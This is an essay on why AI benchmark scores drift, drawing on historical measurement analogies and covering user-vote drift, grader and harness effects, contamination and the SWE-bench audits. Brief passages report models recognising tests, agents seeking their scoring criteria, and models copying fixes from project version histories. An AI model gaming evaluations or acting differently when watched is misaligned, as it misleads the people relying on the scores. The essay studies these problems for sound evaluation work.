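In 1731 Anders Celsius had a line cut into a rock off the Swedish coast near Gävle to mark the average sea level. He believed the sea was falling by about 40 inches a century and wanted later generations to be able to check. Charles Lyell, in *On the Proofs of a Gradual Rising of the Land* (1835), reports that he visited the rock on 3 July 1834 and found the line 2 feet 6½ inches above the water. The chief pilot of Gävle told him to add at least four inches because the wind was holding the water up that day. The sea and the line had moved apart by almost three feet in 103 years.

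The line alone could not show whether the sea or the land had moved. In 1802 John Playfair pointed out that the sea cannot fall in one place without falling everywhere, whereas land can rise in one region and stay still in another. Surveyors who checked the marks along the northern coast in 1820 and 1821 found that the change differed from place to place, and Lyell saw no sign of a recent rise in the far south of Sweden. According to Uppsala University's *Anders Celsius*, the 1731 mark, which Celsius had put on the land as his reference, helped to show that the land itself was rising.

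When an unchanged model's score falls, the cause may be a change in the human judges, the grading program or the test conditions.

### Votes on unchanged models

Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examine whether the users have changed instead. Their data come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote.

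Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were frozen, meaning they were either dated versions that developers publish as unchanging or models with fixed public weights. They compared each pair of models only with the same pair at other times, so the arrival of better models could not distort the result. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and overall it went from 15.5 to 23.3 percent.

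The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers, while ties stayed about as common as before. When voters chose an answer in 2024, they picked the stronger model's as often at the end of the period as at the start. The trend in its share of these choices was 0.00 points a month, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the total change extends no more than 1.9 points in either direction. Over the same months, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, at one point falling 9.4 points below its starting level, but only 8 percent of the votes date from that year.

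### Other possible causes

The answers could have become worse without any change to the models if people asked harder questions, companies ran the models differently, or the website changed.

The public data omit the prompts but record each one's language and length, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven tags, such as "complexity", that a single AI model assigned to all prompts by the same criteria. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for these features, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. On easy, single-question English prompts, it was 1.30 points a month.

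Prompts could still have become harder in ways that the tags miss. The recorded features explain only about 2 percent of the variation in votes. If a complete description of the prompts would explain 10 percent, the unrecorded features would have to be 2.7 times as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones to account for the whole trend. That seems unlikely but possible. Identical prompts would make a better test, and the data flag prompts that recur often. The rise on these was 1.61 points a month, but with so few votes the estimate is not clearly different from zero.

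A company might also have given an unchanged model new instructions or a new limit on the length of its answers. Such changes usually alter how much a model writes, so Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of models whose average answer length had stayed stable. For those pairs, the rise was 1.16 points a month.

The public history of the website's code records 56 changes to the voting page, eleven of them large. If a redesign had made people click "both are bad" more often, the share of those votes should have jumped on that date. The jumps at the eleven large changes averaged 1.6 points in size, the same as at 36 comparison dates. Between changes, the share rose by 1.03 points a month. This is clearly above zero but lower than the main estimate, so changes to the page may explain part of the rise. The dates are also uncertain, because a change to the code may reach visitors later.

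Voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow by network address for at least a month showed a rise of 1.90 points a month, so new people joining the site cannot explain the whole rise. People who started voting later were harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues conclude that standards rose as people got used to better AI. The votes fit this explanation, but closer reading could have produced the same pattern. Because the average quality of the models on the site rose in almost a straight line, any other steadily growing influence would fit the data about as well.

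### Why the ranking held

A voter's choice between two answers depends on the difference between them, which stays the same when the voter's standard changes. Suppose a voter would give one answer 6 out of 10 and the other 4. If the voter accepts anything from 5 upwards, only the first answer is acceptable. If the standard rises to 7, neither is acceptable, but the first is still better by 2 points.

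The same reasoning applies to a benchmark that becomes harder. Under the logistic formula with a slope of 1, two models with capabilities of 2 and 1 would score as follows:

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Weaker model | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Difference in percentage points | 15 | 23 | 15 |
| Ratio of their odds of success | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

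The models' order and the ratio of their odds of success are the same in every column, but the gap between them in percentage points changes. Comparing scores from different columns can hide progress. If testers run the weaker model at difficulty 0 and the stronger one a year later at difficulty 1, both score 73 percent.

Similarly, the share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena changed little even as models improved. According to Chen and colleagues, a typical model of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against a typical model of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. "Both are bad" made up 19.4 percent of all votes in the first month and 20.6 percent in the last.

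Frozen models let researchers correct for the drift. If the share of "both are bad" votes rises by 7 points on one model's pairs and by 6 points on pairs of other frozen models, the corrected rise for the first model is 1 point. Chen and colleagues made this correction for the 18 models with the most suitable data, estimating the monthly changes for each model only from pairs that did not include it. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 seemed to be getting worse, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a clear upward trend.

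The votes moved by similar amounts for nearly every model, unlike the Swedish marks, whose uneven movement suggested that the land had moved. This suggests that the cause was the voters or something else that all the models had in common. The correction works whether voters' standards rose or prompts became harder, so its success does not show which happened. The correction also hides whether a chatbot meets today's standards, which people choosing one need to know. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

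### A different grader

Many benchmarks now use an AI model as the judge. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, built programming benchmarks from Meta's code. A grader compares an AI agent's work with the change Meta's engineers made. On two related benchmarks, of 105 and 150 tasks, they had GPT-5.5 grade all the work twice and Claude Opus 4.8 grade it once. Opus 4.8 gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents in the same order. Up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, but these changes explained almost none of the variation in scores, so chance does not explain the gap well.

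A pass mark can magnify such a shift. Suppose an attempt needs 75 points out of 100 to pass, and the old grader gives 30 percent of attempts between 65 and 74 points. If the new grader scores each of these 11.5 points higher, they all pass, and the pass rate rises by 30 percentage points. Shahidi and colleagues therefore keep the same grader for as long as they use a benchmark, and advise resetting the pass mark if the grader changes.

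In 1777 the Royal Society's committee could publish a table of corrections for air pressure because pressure raises or lowers the boiling point equally for every thermometer. Testers could likewise subtract 11.5 points if the new grader raised every agent's score by the same amount. Two benchmarks at one company are too little evidence to assume this holds elsewhere. A grader might be biased towards models from its own developer, which could also change the agents' ranking.

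Ranking models in the correct order does not prove that a grader works. Shahidi and colleagues tried a grader that read only the agent's own account of its work, not the code. It ranked stronger models above weaker ones, but it passed 90 to 96 percent of the attempts.

Testers can store an agent's work and have both the old and new graders mark it, whereas thermometer makers could not measure past weather again with a new instrument. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, use version numbers to show when regrading is enough. If the second part of the number changes, testers should grade the stored attempts again, but if the first part changes, they must run the models again because the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed.

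### One model in several harnesses

Changing the harness, the software around the model, requires new runs and can have a large effect on scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) give scores for the same model in different harnesses. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the harness the same and varied how much the model reasoned, as did Shahidi and colleagues.

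| Model and benchmark | What changed | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro | Standard harness, then Claude Code | 45.9%, 55.4% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* |
| GPT-4o on τ-bench, 15 tasks | Worst and best of four harnesses | 40.0%, 66.7% | *The Double Measurement Confound* |
| GPT-6 Sol on EverydayBench | Low effort, then maximum | 29.9%, 45.5% | Huang and colleagues |
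| Claude Opus 4.7 on Meta's benchmarks | Low effort, then high | 54.4%, 60.6% | Shahidi and colleagues |

Some harness effects are smaller than they look, because scores also vary between runs of the same setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. On τ-bench, the 27-point gap between the worst and best harness is a difference of only four tasks.

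Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, allowed for this by repeating runs without any change. They put seven models into three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13 percent of tasks, and so did repeating the run with the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were no more than 5 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three models on 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3 percent of the variation in success, against 2.7 percent for the model and 32 percent for the task. It had more effect on the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) used. The model Kimi K3 used twice as many per solved task in one harness as in another.

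The exceptions are the main difficulty because they depend on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. Liu and Han link this to answers that hit a length limit, which OpenCode did not let the model continue. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. *ShellBench* (2026) tested eleven models in five harnesses. It found that in Claude Code, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its own average, while in OpenClaw, models typically stayed within 1.4 points of theirs.

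Nobody can therefore draw up a table of harness corrections like the committee's table for air pressure, because OpenCode would need points added for one model and subtracted for another. Comparisons between models are unreliable too, because changing the harness does not shift all models' scores equally. On τ-bench, one of the four harnesses tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Testers have to specify the harness, as the committee specified an air pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury, or test every model in several harnesses and report all the results.

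Another way to deal with time limits is to make them long enough that they rarely affect the score. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower in one harness than in another on Terminal-Bench, and that a longer time limit closed the gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the longer limit reduced a 30-point gap to 5. The lower-scoring harness had mostly made the model slower. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now allow 8 hours for every task, a limit that leading models rarely reach. The committee of 1777 did something similar when it moved the thermometer from the water into the steam, where the depth of the water no longer mattered. With such a long limit, however, the score reflects little about a model's speed.

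### Packages and websites

Some tasks change although nobody edits them, because they depend on software or websites that other people maintain. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 43 percent of the faulty tasks, the cause was a change in something outside the benchmark, such as a software package. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two AI models, lists nine Terminal-Bench tasks that their developers had to repair for this reason. The developers also had to keep one package at an old version to run SWE-bench Verified reliably. Without such repairs, a model may fail a task this year that it would have solved last year, only because an update has broken the installation.

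Fixing the version of a package is like specifying the air pressure when calibrating a thermometer, and it works well for software that testers can store. Buchanan and colleagues repaired all 28 tasks, including those with faulty tests or too little memory, and ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, but scores changed more. On the overall trend, an agent that scored 60 percent before the repairs would score about 64.5 percent after them. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than expected from this trend and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost ground.

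Testers cannot keep the live web from changing. EverydayBench gives agents tasks such as recommending a flat to rent, and its grader checks their claims against the web pages they cite. When Huang and colleagues graded the same finished work again later, the average score fell from 69.0 percent to 63.0 after 20 days and 61.4 after 30. Prices and availability had changed, so advice that was right when the agent gave it had become wrong. They found no systematic decline when they ran three agents afresh 30 days apart and graded each run immediately. Testers using this benchmark therefore have to specify the delay before grading.

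Benchmarks with stored answers go out of date when the websites they use change, because a model that reads the current site correctly can fail for not giving the old answer. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47 percent of the Mind2Web tasks it checked were no longer possible or had outdated solutions. In *WebFovea* (2026), the stored answers to 13 of 100 tasks no longer matched the live site or used a different definition from the site's.

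Scores can become even harder to compare when each team makes its own repairs to a benchmark. The creators of WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on real websites, have not kept it up to date. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that the company Browser Use left out 55 tasks it considered impossible, though many were only difficult. Another company, Skyvern, rewrote tasks, in one case changing the five-star rating required of a cookie recipe to at least 4.5 stars. *Back to Basics* (2026) used 536 of the tasks, moved the dates in 64 of them forward by three years, and warned that its results are not comparable with those on the full set. Without such a warning, a reader would assume that all these scores came from the same test, much as buyers before 1777 assumed that 212 °F meant the same on every thermometer.

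## Leaked and faulty reference tasks

The comparison with thermometers fails most seriously when reference tasks leak into training data. Melting ice stays at the same temperature however often people measure it, but a published task can lose its value through use, because the task, its solution or discussions of it can end up in the training data of models that are later tested on it. Testers can store an old software package or specify a harness, but they can't remove a task from a model that has already trained on it.

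### How models get the answers

In verbatim leakage, the training data contain the task and its answer. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) also counts reworded and translated copies as direct leakage, because keeping the task secret would have prevented them too. Secrecy doesn't help if the testers wrote the task from public material. For example, a private set of medical questions based on published case reports may test whether a model has trained on the reports.

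Solutions can also leak while a model works on a task. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of SWE-bench in which 32.67 percent of successful fixes were for bugs whose solution was in the bug report or its comments. A model with web access may find a published answer key, and one with a project's full version history may find the change that fixed the bug. Whether this happens depends on the harness and the model, so Angulo and colleagues want testers to record it for every run.

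A developer can raise a model's score without any leak by training it on thousands of problems that resemble a benchmark's. The model may then learn the pattern of those problems better than the skill they are meant to test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that this can happen in good faith, because researchers keep the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark, and the techniques in use gradually come to suit it. One check is to change the names and numbers in the problems, add an irrelevant clause, and see how far the score falls.

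A model may also recognise a test without knowing any of the answers. If it then works differently than it does for ordinary users, its score is a poor guide to how well it will work for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI sought information on how their work was scored.

### How much a leak adds

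Suppose a model can solve a fraction p of a benchmark's tasks by its own ability and has memorised the answers to a fraction q, chosen at random. Memory helps only on tasks it would otherwise have failed, so its score is

p + q(1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the score rises from 50 to 60 percent. The odds of success rise from 1 to 1.5. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1.5, which is 0.405, by the benchmark's slope gives the apparent gain in capability. With the slopes that Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the gain is 1.9 or 5.1 index points:

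| Score without the leak | Score with a fifth of the tasks memorised | Gain at slope 0.21 (ARC-AGI) | Gain at slope 0.08 (WeirdML) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 6.0 points | 15.7 points |
| 50% | 60% | 1.9 points | 5.1 points |
| 90% | 92% | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |

These gains apply only if the model's capability is estimated from this benchmark alone. An index that combines many benchmarks would move less if only one of them leaked. The first row shows that a leak distorts the estimate most when the benchmark is still very hard for the model.

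The formula has the same form as the one for guessing on a multiple-choice test. If testers knew that q was 0.2, they could correct an observed score of 60 percent as Epoch does for guessing, and recover the true score of (60 − 20)/80 = 50 percent. Testers can work out the chance of a correct guess from the number of answer options, but outsiders rarely know what a model has memorised, and q differs from model to model.

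Even a leak that reaches every model equally makes a benchmark less informative. If two models that would otherwise score 50 and 73 percent have each memorised a fifth of the tasks, they score 60 and 78 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 23 points to 18. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) likewise argues that tasks separate models less well after exposure, and that the remaining useful information is concentrated in the hardest tasks.

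### One leaked anchor moves a whole generation

A leak does more damage when testers use the task to link two scales. In the earlier example, three shared tasks had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −3, −2 and −1 on a scale calibrated on new models, so testers had to add 2 to the new numbers. If the last task leaks and its new difficulty comes out at −4, the average of the new difficulties drops from −2 to −3, and testers add 3 instead. Every new model's score is then one unit too high, even if the model never trained on the leaked task, and the progress between the generations looks 50 percent larger than it was.

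The spread of the difficulties does not reveal the leak, because −4, −3 and −2 are as far apart as −3, −2 and −1. Comparing the tasks one by one does, since they imply shifts of 2, 2 and 5. But this leak is extreme, because the difficulty reaches −4 only if the average success rate rises from 73 to 98 percent, and for that about 93 percent of the new models must have memorised the answer. If only a fifth of them had, the task's difficulty would be −1.3 and the implied shift 2.3, which testers could easily mistake for noise.

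Using more anchors helps if they leak independently. With 30 anchors, one that appears 3 units too easy shifts the average by only 0.1. But tasks from the same public collection are likely to leak together.

A faulty task can cause the opposite error. If its grader rejects half of all correct solutions, no model's expected pass rate can exceed 50 percent. As models improve, the task seems to become harder relative to the others, and a link that relies on it understates their progress.

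### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired version of SWE-bench. To create it, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, three engineers to each problem, and released the 500 it kept in August 2024. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

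OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, one test loads a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

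The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 percent of all 500. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI became suspicious of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 named roughly the version of Django that introduced the parameter, a fact given in the public release notes. It also wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior", so it had identified the task as a test.

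To find out how widespread the leak was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of both the description and the fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

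These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but don't show how much this raised their scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also notes that OpenAI may have a competitive interest, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. But at least one rival, Anthropic, shares the concern. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), it screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspicious problems out of its headline scores.

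Faulty tasks and leaks make each other worse, because a model that has memorised a task's fix can meet requirements missing from the description. Suppose 16 percent of tasks have such missing requirements, and a model solves none of these and 90 percent of the rest, for a score of 75.6 percent. If it has memorised the fixes for a fifth of all the tasks, it solves 92 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the faulty ones, and its score rises to 80.5 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the gain comes from the faulty tasks. Near the top of such a benchmark, a lead of a few points may reflect exposure to leaked fixes more than skill.

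### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder than SWE-bench Verified. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that the public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas Verified uses only Python. CAIS also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro. When OpenAI recommended the benchmark, OpenAI's contamination check had found only a few cases, milder than those in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

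The best models' scores then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, which multiplied their odds of success by about 13. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds had risen by a factor of 1.4 over the six months that prompted OpenAI's first audit. Some of this difference is expected, because scores on SWE-bench Verified were already close to the ceiling and the two sets may have different slopes.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's version history. Replacing it with another benchmark changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. After the replacement, its overall score rose from 65 to 76.

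OpenAI audited the new benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined these by running the tests and reading the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and retracted its recommendation without naming a replacement.

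Some tests required details that the task descriptions didn't state, and some descriptions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. Other descriptions were misleading, such as one that specified a single space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tests were so lenient that incomplete fixes passed.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes another auditor, who went through the whole set and judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two counts also include tasks whose main fault is a lenient test, which does not make a task unsolvable. Without those tasks, the counts fall to about 23 and 25 percent, closer to this estimate. If the remaining faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 77 percent, yet the best reached 80.3. Some models must therefore have passed tasks that the auditors considered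 unfair, whether by guessing the hidden requirement, remembering it or copying the solution.

The two audits came after companies had used the scores to promote models and choose products. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with a record of its audits, leakage checks and hidden requirements, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

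### Old tests against new ones

Comparing a model's scores on an old test and a new one like it can overstate the effect of a leak if the new test is harder. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model solved 58.5 percent of the problems from the AIME mathematics competition of 1983 to 2024, but only 36.7 percent of the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training ended. The model was right every time it finished its reasoning, and most of the 22-point gap arose because it finished less often on the new problems. The clearest sign that it had memorized answers was that it correctly answered 6.6 percent of the old problems on which its reasoning never reached a conclusion, and none of the new ones. Those answers account for only about 2.5 points of the gap.

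Testers can separate difficulty from memory by using test-takers who have seen neither test. Suppose a new model scores 60 percent on the old test and 50 percent on the new one, while a frozen model from before the old test's publication scores 60 and 54. The new test is then about 6 points harder, and the other 4 points of the new model's drop come from its exposure to the old test.

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares models' results on Vietnam's 2025 school examinations, which had been public for over a year, with their results on the unseen 2026 papers, using students' marks to adjust for changes in difficulty. Across ten subjects, the models' advantage on the older papers was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

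*GIM* (2026), a benchmark with a public and a private half, also found little sign of leakage. Across 47 model configurations, abilities estimated from the two halves correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public half. This is good evidence against a leak that favours particular models. But a leak that helped all the models equally could go unnoticed if the tasks' difficulties were estimated from the same models, because the public tasks would look easier.

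New tasks can contain old material, since new software projects often reuse older code and documentation. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 projects created after the training cutoffs reported by the developers of three models. Its memorisation test flagged 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model, compared with about 29 expected by chance.

### Rewording and disguise

Researchers can mostly avoid the problem of unequal difficulty by keeping the task and changing its appearance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the software projects in SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, reordering and rewriting code, and rewording the bug reports, but left the bugs in place. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for three models, and by 14.4 points for a fourth, which was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest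 signs of leakage. Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the bug reports alone lowered the share by at most 2 points.

If memorised answers explained the whole fall, the formula above would put q between 0.13 and 0.25. This is plausible, since each model the team questioned could recall specific parts of the fix or its tests for more than 18 percent of the tasks. Strange names might also make any project harder to work with, so the team disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that familiarity caused the fall, but with so few successes, a fall in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks. Familiarity also covers more than memorised answers, since an engineer who knows Django well would be slower too if someone renamed all its parts.

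In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested how rewording affects scores on 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 200 from the science benchmark ARC. They wrote two new versions of each question, keeping the answer the same. For five open models, the difference in score between the original and new versions ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none was clearly distinguishable from zero.

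They then deliberately leaked arithmetic questions to four small models. Training on the original wording raised accuracy on that wording by 25 points relative to questions left out of the training, but it also raised accuracy on unseen reworded versions by 19 points. An auditor comparing the two wordings would find only a 6-point advantage and miss about three-quarters of the leak (95 percent interval: half to all of it). On ARC, the comparison missed a 49-point leak completely because the reworded questions kept the same answer options. Larger models with less concentrated exposure may behave differently, but a rewording test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a benchmark hasn't leaked.

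Testing models on entirely new problems can reveal more. Opoku and Banahene cite GSM1k, an earlier study that used new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8 percent for some model families and hardly at all for others.

### Why a ranking can survive a leak

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, treat a leaked question as an anchor that has become easier for the models that memorised it. They compared existing results from 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The models' rankings on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 when newly written questions replaced the reworded ones. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage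 on the original questions in both comparisons.

The method can detect large leaks. Models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions showed an average advantage of 18.7 percentage points, and one of them dropped 17 places on GSM8K when scored on the reworded questions. Models trained only on the legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. But Xiao and Cheng stress that the method can't detect a leak that helps every model equally.

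A leaked task does little harm to a ranking of models released at about the same time. On a scale meant to last, the leak looks like progress, because models that finished training before the task became public cannot have memorised it, while most later ones may have.

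## How a set of reference tasks could be kept and replaced

Reference tasks leak, turn out to be faulty or become too easy, so anyone who maintains a capability scale has to replace them while keeping new scores comparable with old ones. Thermometry and school testing suggest a seven-step procedure. AI testers already carry out some of the steps, though nobody seems to have combined all seven.

| Step | Current state |
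|---|---|
| 1. Choose tasks across a wide range of difficulty | In use for whole benchmarks, tried out for single questions |
| 2. Specify the harness and the grader | In use |
| 3. Divide the tasks into parallel sealed forms | Private test sets in use, parallel forms only proposed |
| 4. Calibrate the forms on frozen open-weight models | Proposed |
| 5. Hold the tasks' values fixed within a version | Tried out on existing results |
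| 6. Run the old and new forms together before retiring the old one | In use for some revisions |
| 7. Publish conversions with their uncertainty | Proposed |

A form is one complete version of a test. Forms are parallel if they test the same skills at the same difficulty, and sealed if outsiders cannot read them.

### A rule for choosing anchors

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast the price of AI services falls at constant capability, which requires a scale that covers both older and newer models. A benchmark can anchor this scale if it has scores for at least ten models released before 1 July 2024 and at least ten released after. The later models' scores must also have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points, which excludes benchmarks that no longer separate recent models.

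Ten of 64 benchmarks qualified, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU and METR's time horizons. Some barely passed, such as HellaSwag, an older test of common sense, which had exactly ten later models. Only four benchmarks would have qualified if the minimum had been twenty models on each side.

The anchors ranked models similarly but not identically. The median rank correlation between pairs of anchors was 0.809, or 0.823 for pairs with at least twenty models in common. The weakly correlated pairs in this second group all involved the arithmetic test GSM8K and an older test of knowledge, which may measure partly different abilities.

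Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could check worked differently for models from different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways. Leaving out those six anchors hardly changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998) but changed the gaps between their scores. When Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, leaving out the six reduced the estimated fall in price at constant capability from about 59 percent a year to 32 percent. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance.

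Seven of the anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so Zhu could not compare models from before and after the anchors were published. Testers could make that comparison possible for new tasks by running a group of frozen models on the tasks before they are published.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues tested two ways of choosing individual questions as anchors. One grouped a benchmark's questions by difficulty and slope (how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones), then took the most typical question from each group. The other took the questions with the steepest slopes. The steepest questions predicted models' full scores much less accurately, because they represented only a narrow part of the benchmark.

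### The number of tasks

Suppose a form has 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, and a model solves about half of them. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Near 50 percent, the logistic curve rises by a quarter of its slope parameter for each unit of capability. If the form has a slope of 0.21, as ARC-AGI does on the Epoch index, the score rises by 0.21/4 = 0.0525 per index point. The sampling error is therefore 0.05/0.0525, or about 0.95 index points.

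Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The error also grows as the model moves away from the form's difficulty:

| Model's score | Error with 100 tasks | Error with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 index points | 0.48 index points |
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 98% | 3.4 | 1.7 |

A form with a gentler slope needs more tasks. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, it would need about 690 to reach an error of 0.95 points.

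The best models have recently gained about 14 index points a year, so 0.95 points is less than a month of progress. A hundred tasks are therefore enough to track the trend from year to year, but not to separate closely matched models. Shahidi and colleagues found that differences on benchmarks of about 100 tasks are rarely statistically significant. With 552 tasks, they could distinguish GPT-5.5, which passed 65.8 percent, from GPT-5.4, which passed 60.5 percent. At a slope of 0.21, that gap would be about 1.1 index points.

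The sampling error matters most when testers replace the tasks. If two models attempt the same 100 tasks, an unusually easy selection raises both scores, but not the score of a model tested later on a new selection. A 2026 NIST report that Costa cites distinguishes accuracy on one fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of questions. Running a model more times on the same tasks does not remove the sampling error. In two of Shahidi and colleagues' benchmarks, differences between tasks accounted for 65 to 73 percent of the variation in scores.

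### The harness and the forms

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how closely testers can specify a harness. Most agent tasks ran in the same software, with a limit of 500,000 or 1 million "weighted tokens", depending on the benchmark. Each output token counts as 1, each unique input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, including repeats, adds another 0.02. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 400,000 are unique, uses 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, just under the lower limit.

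CAISI ran the model on its own servers and checked the setup by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. CAISI's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

The grader has to stay the same too. If people do the grading, testers can include frozen models in each round and use those models' results to remove most of the drift in grading, as Chen and colleagues did with votes on Chatbot Arena.

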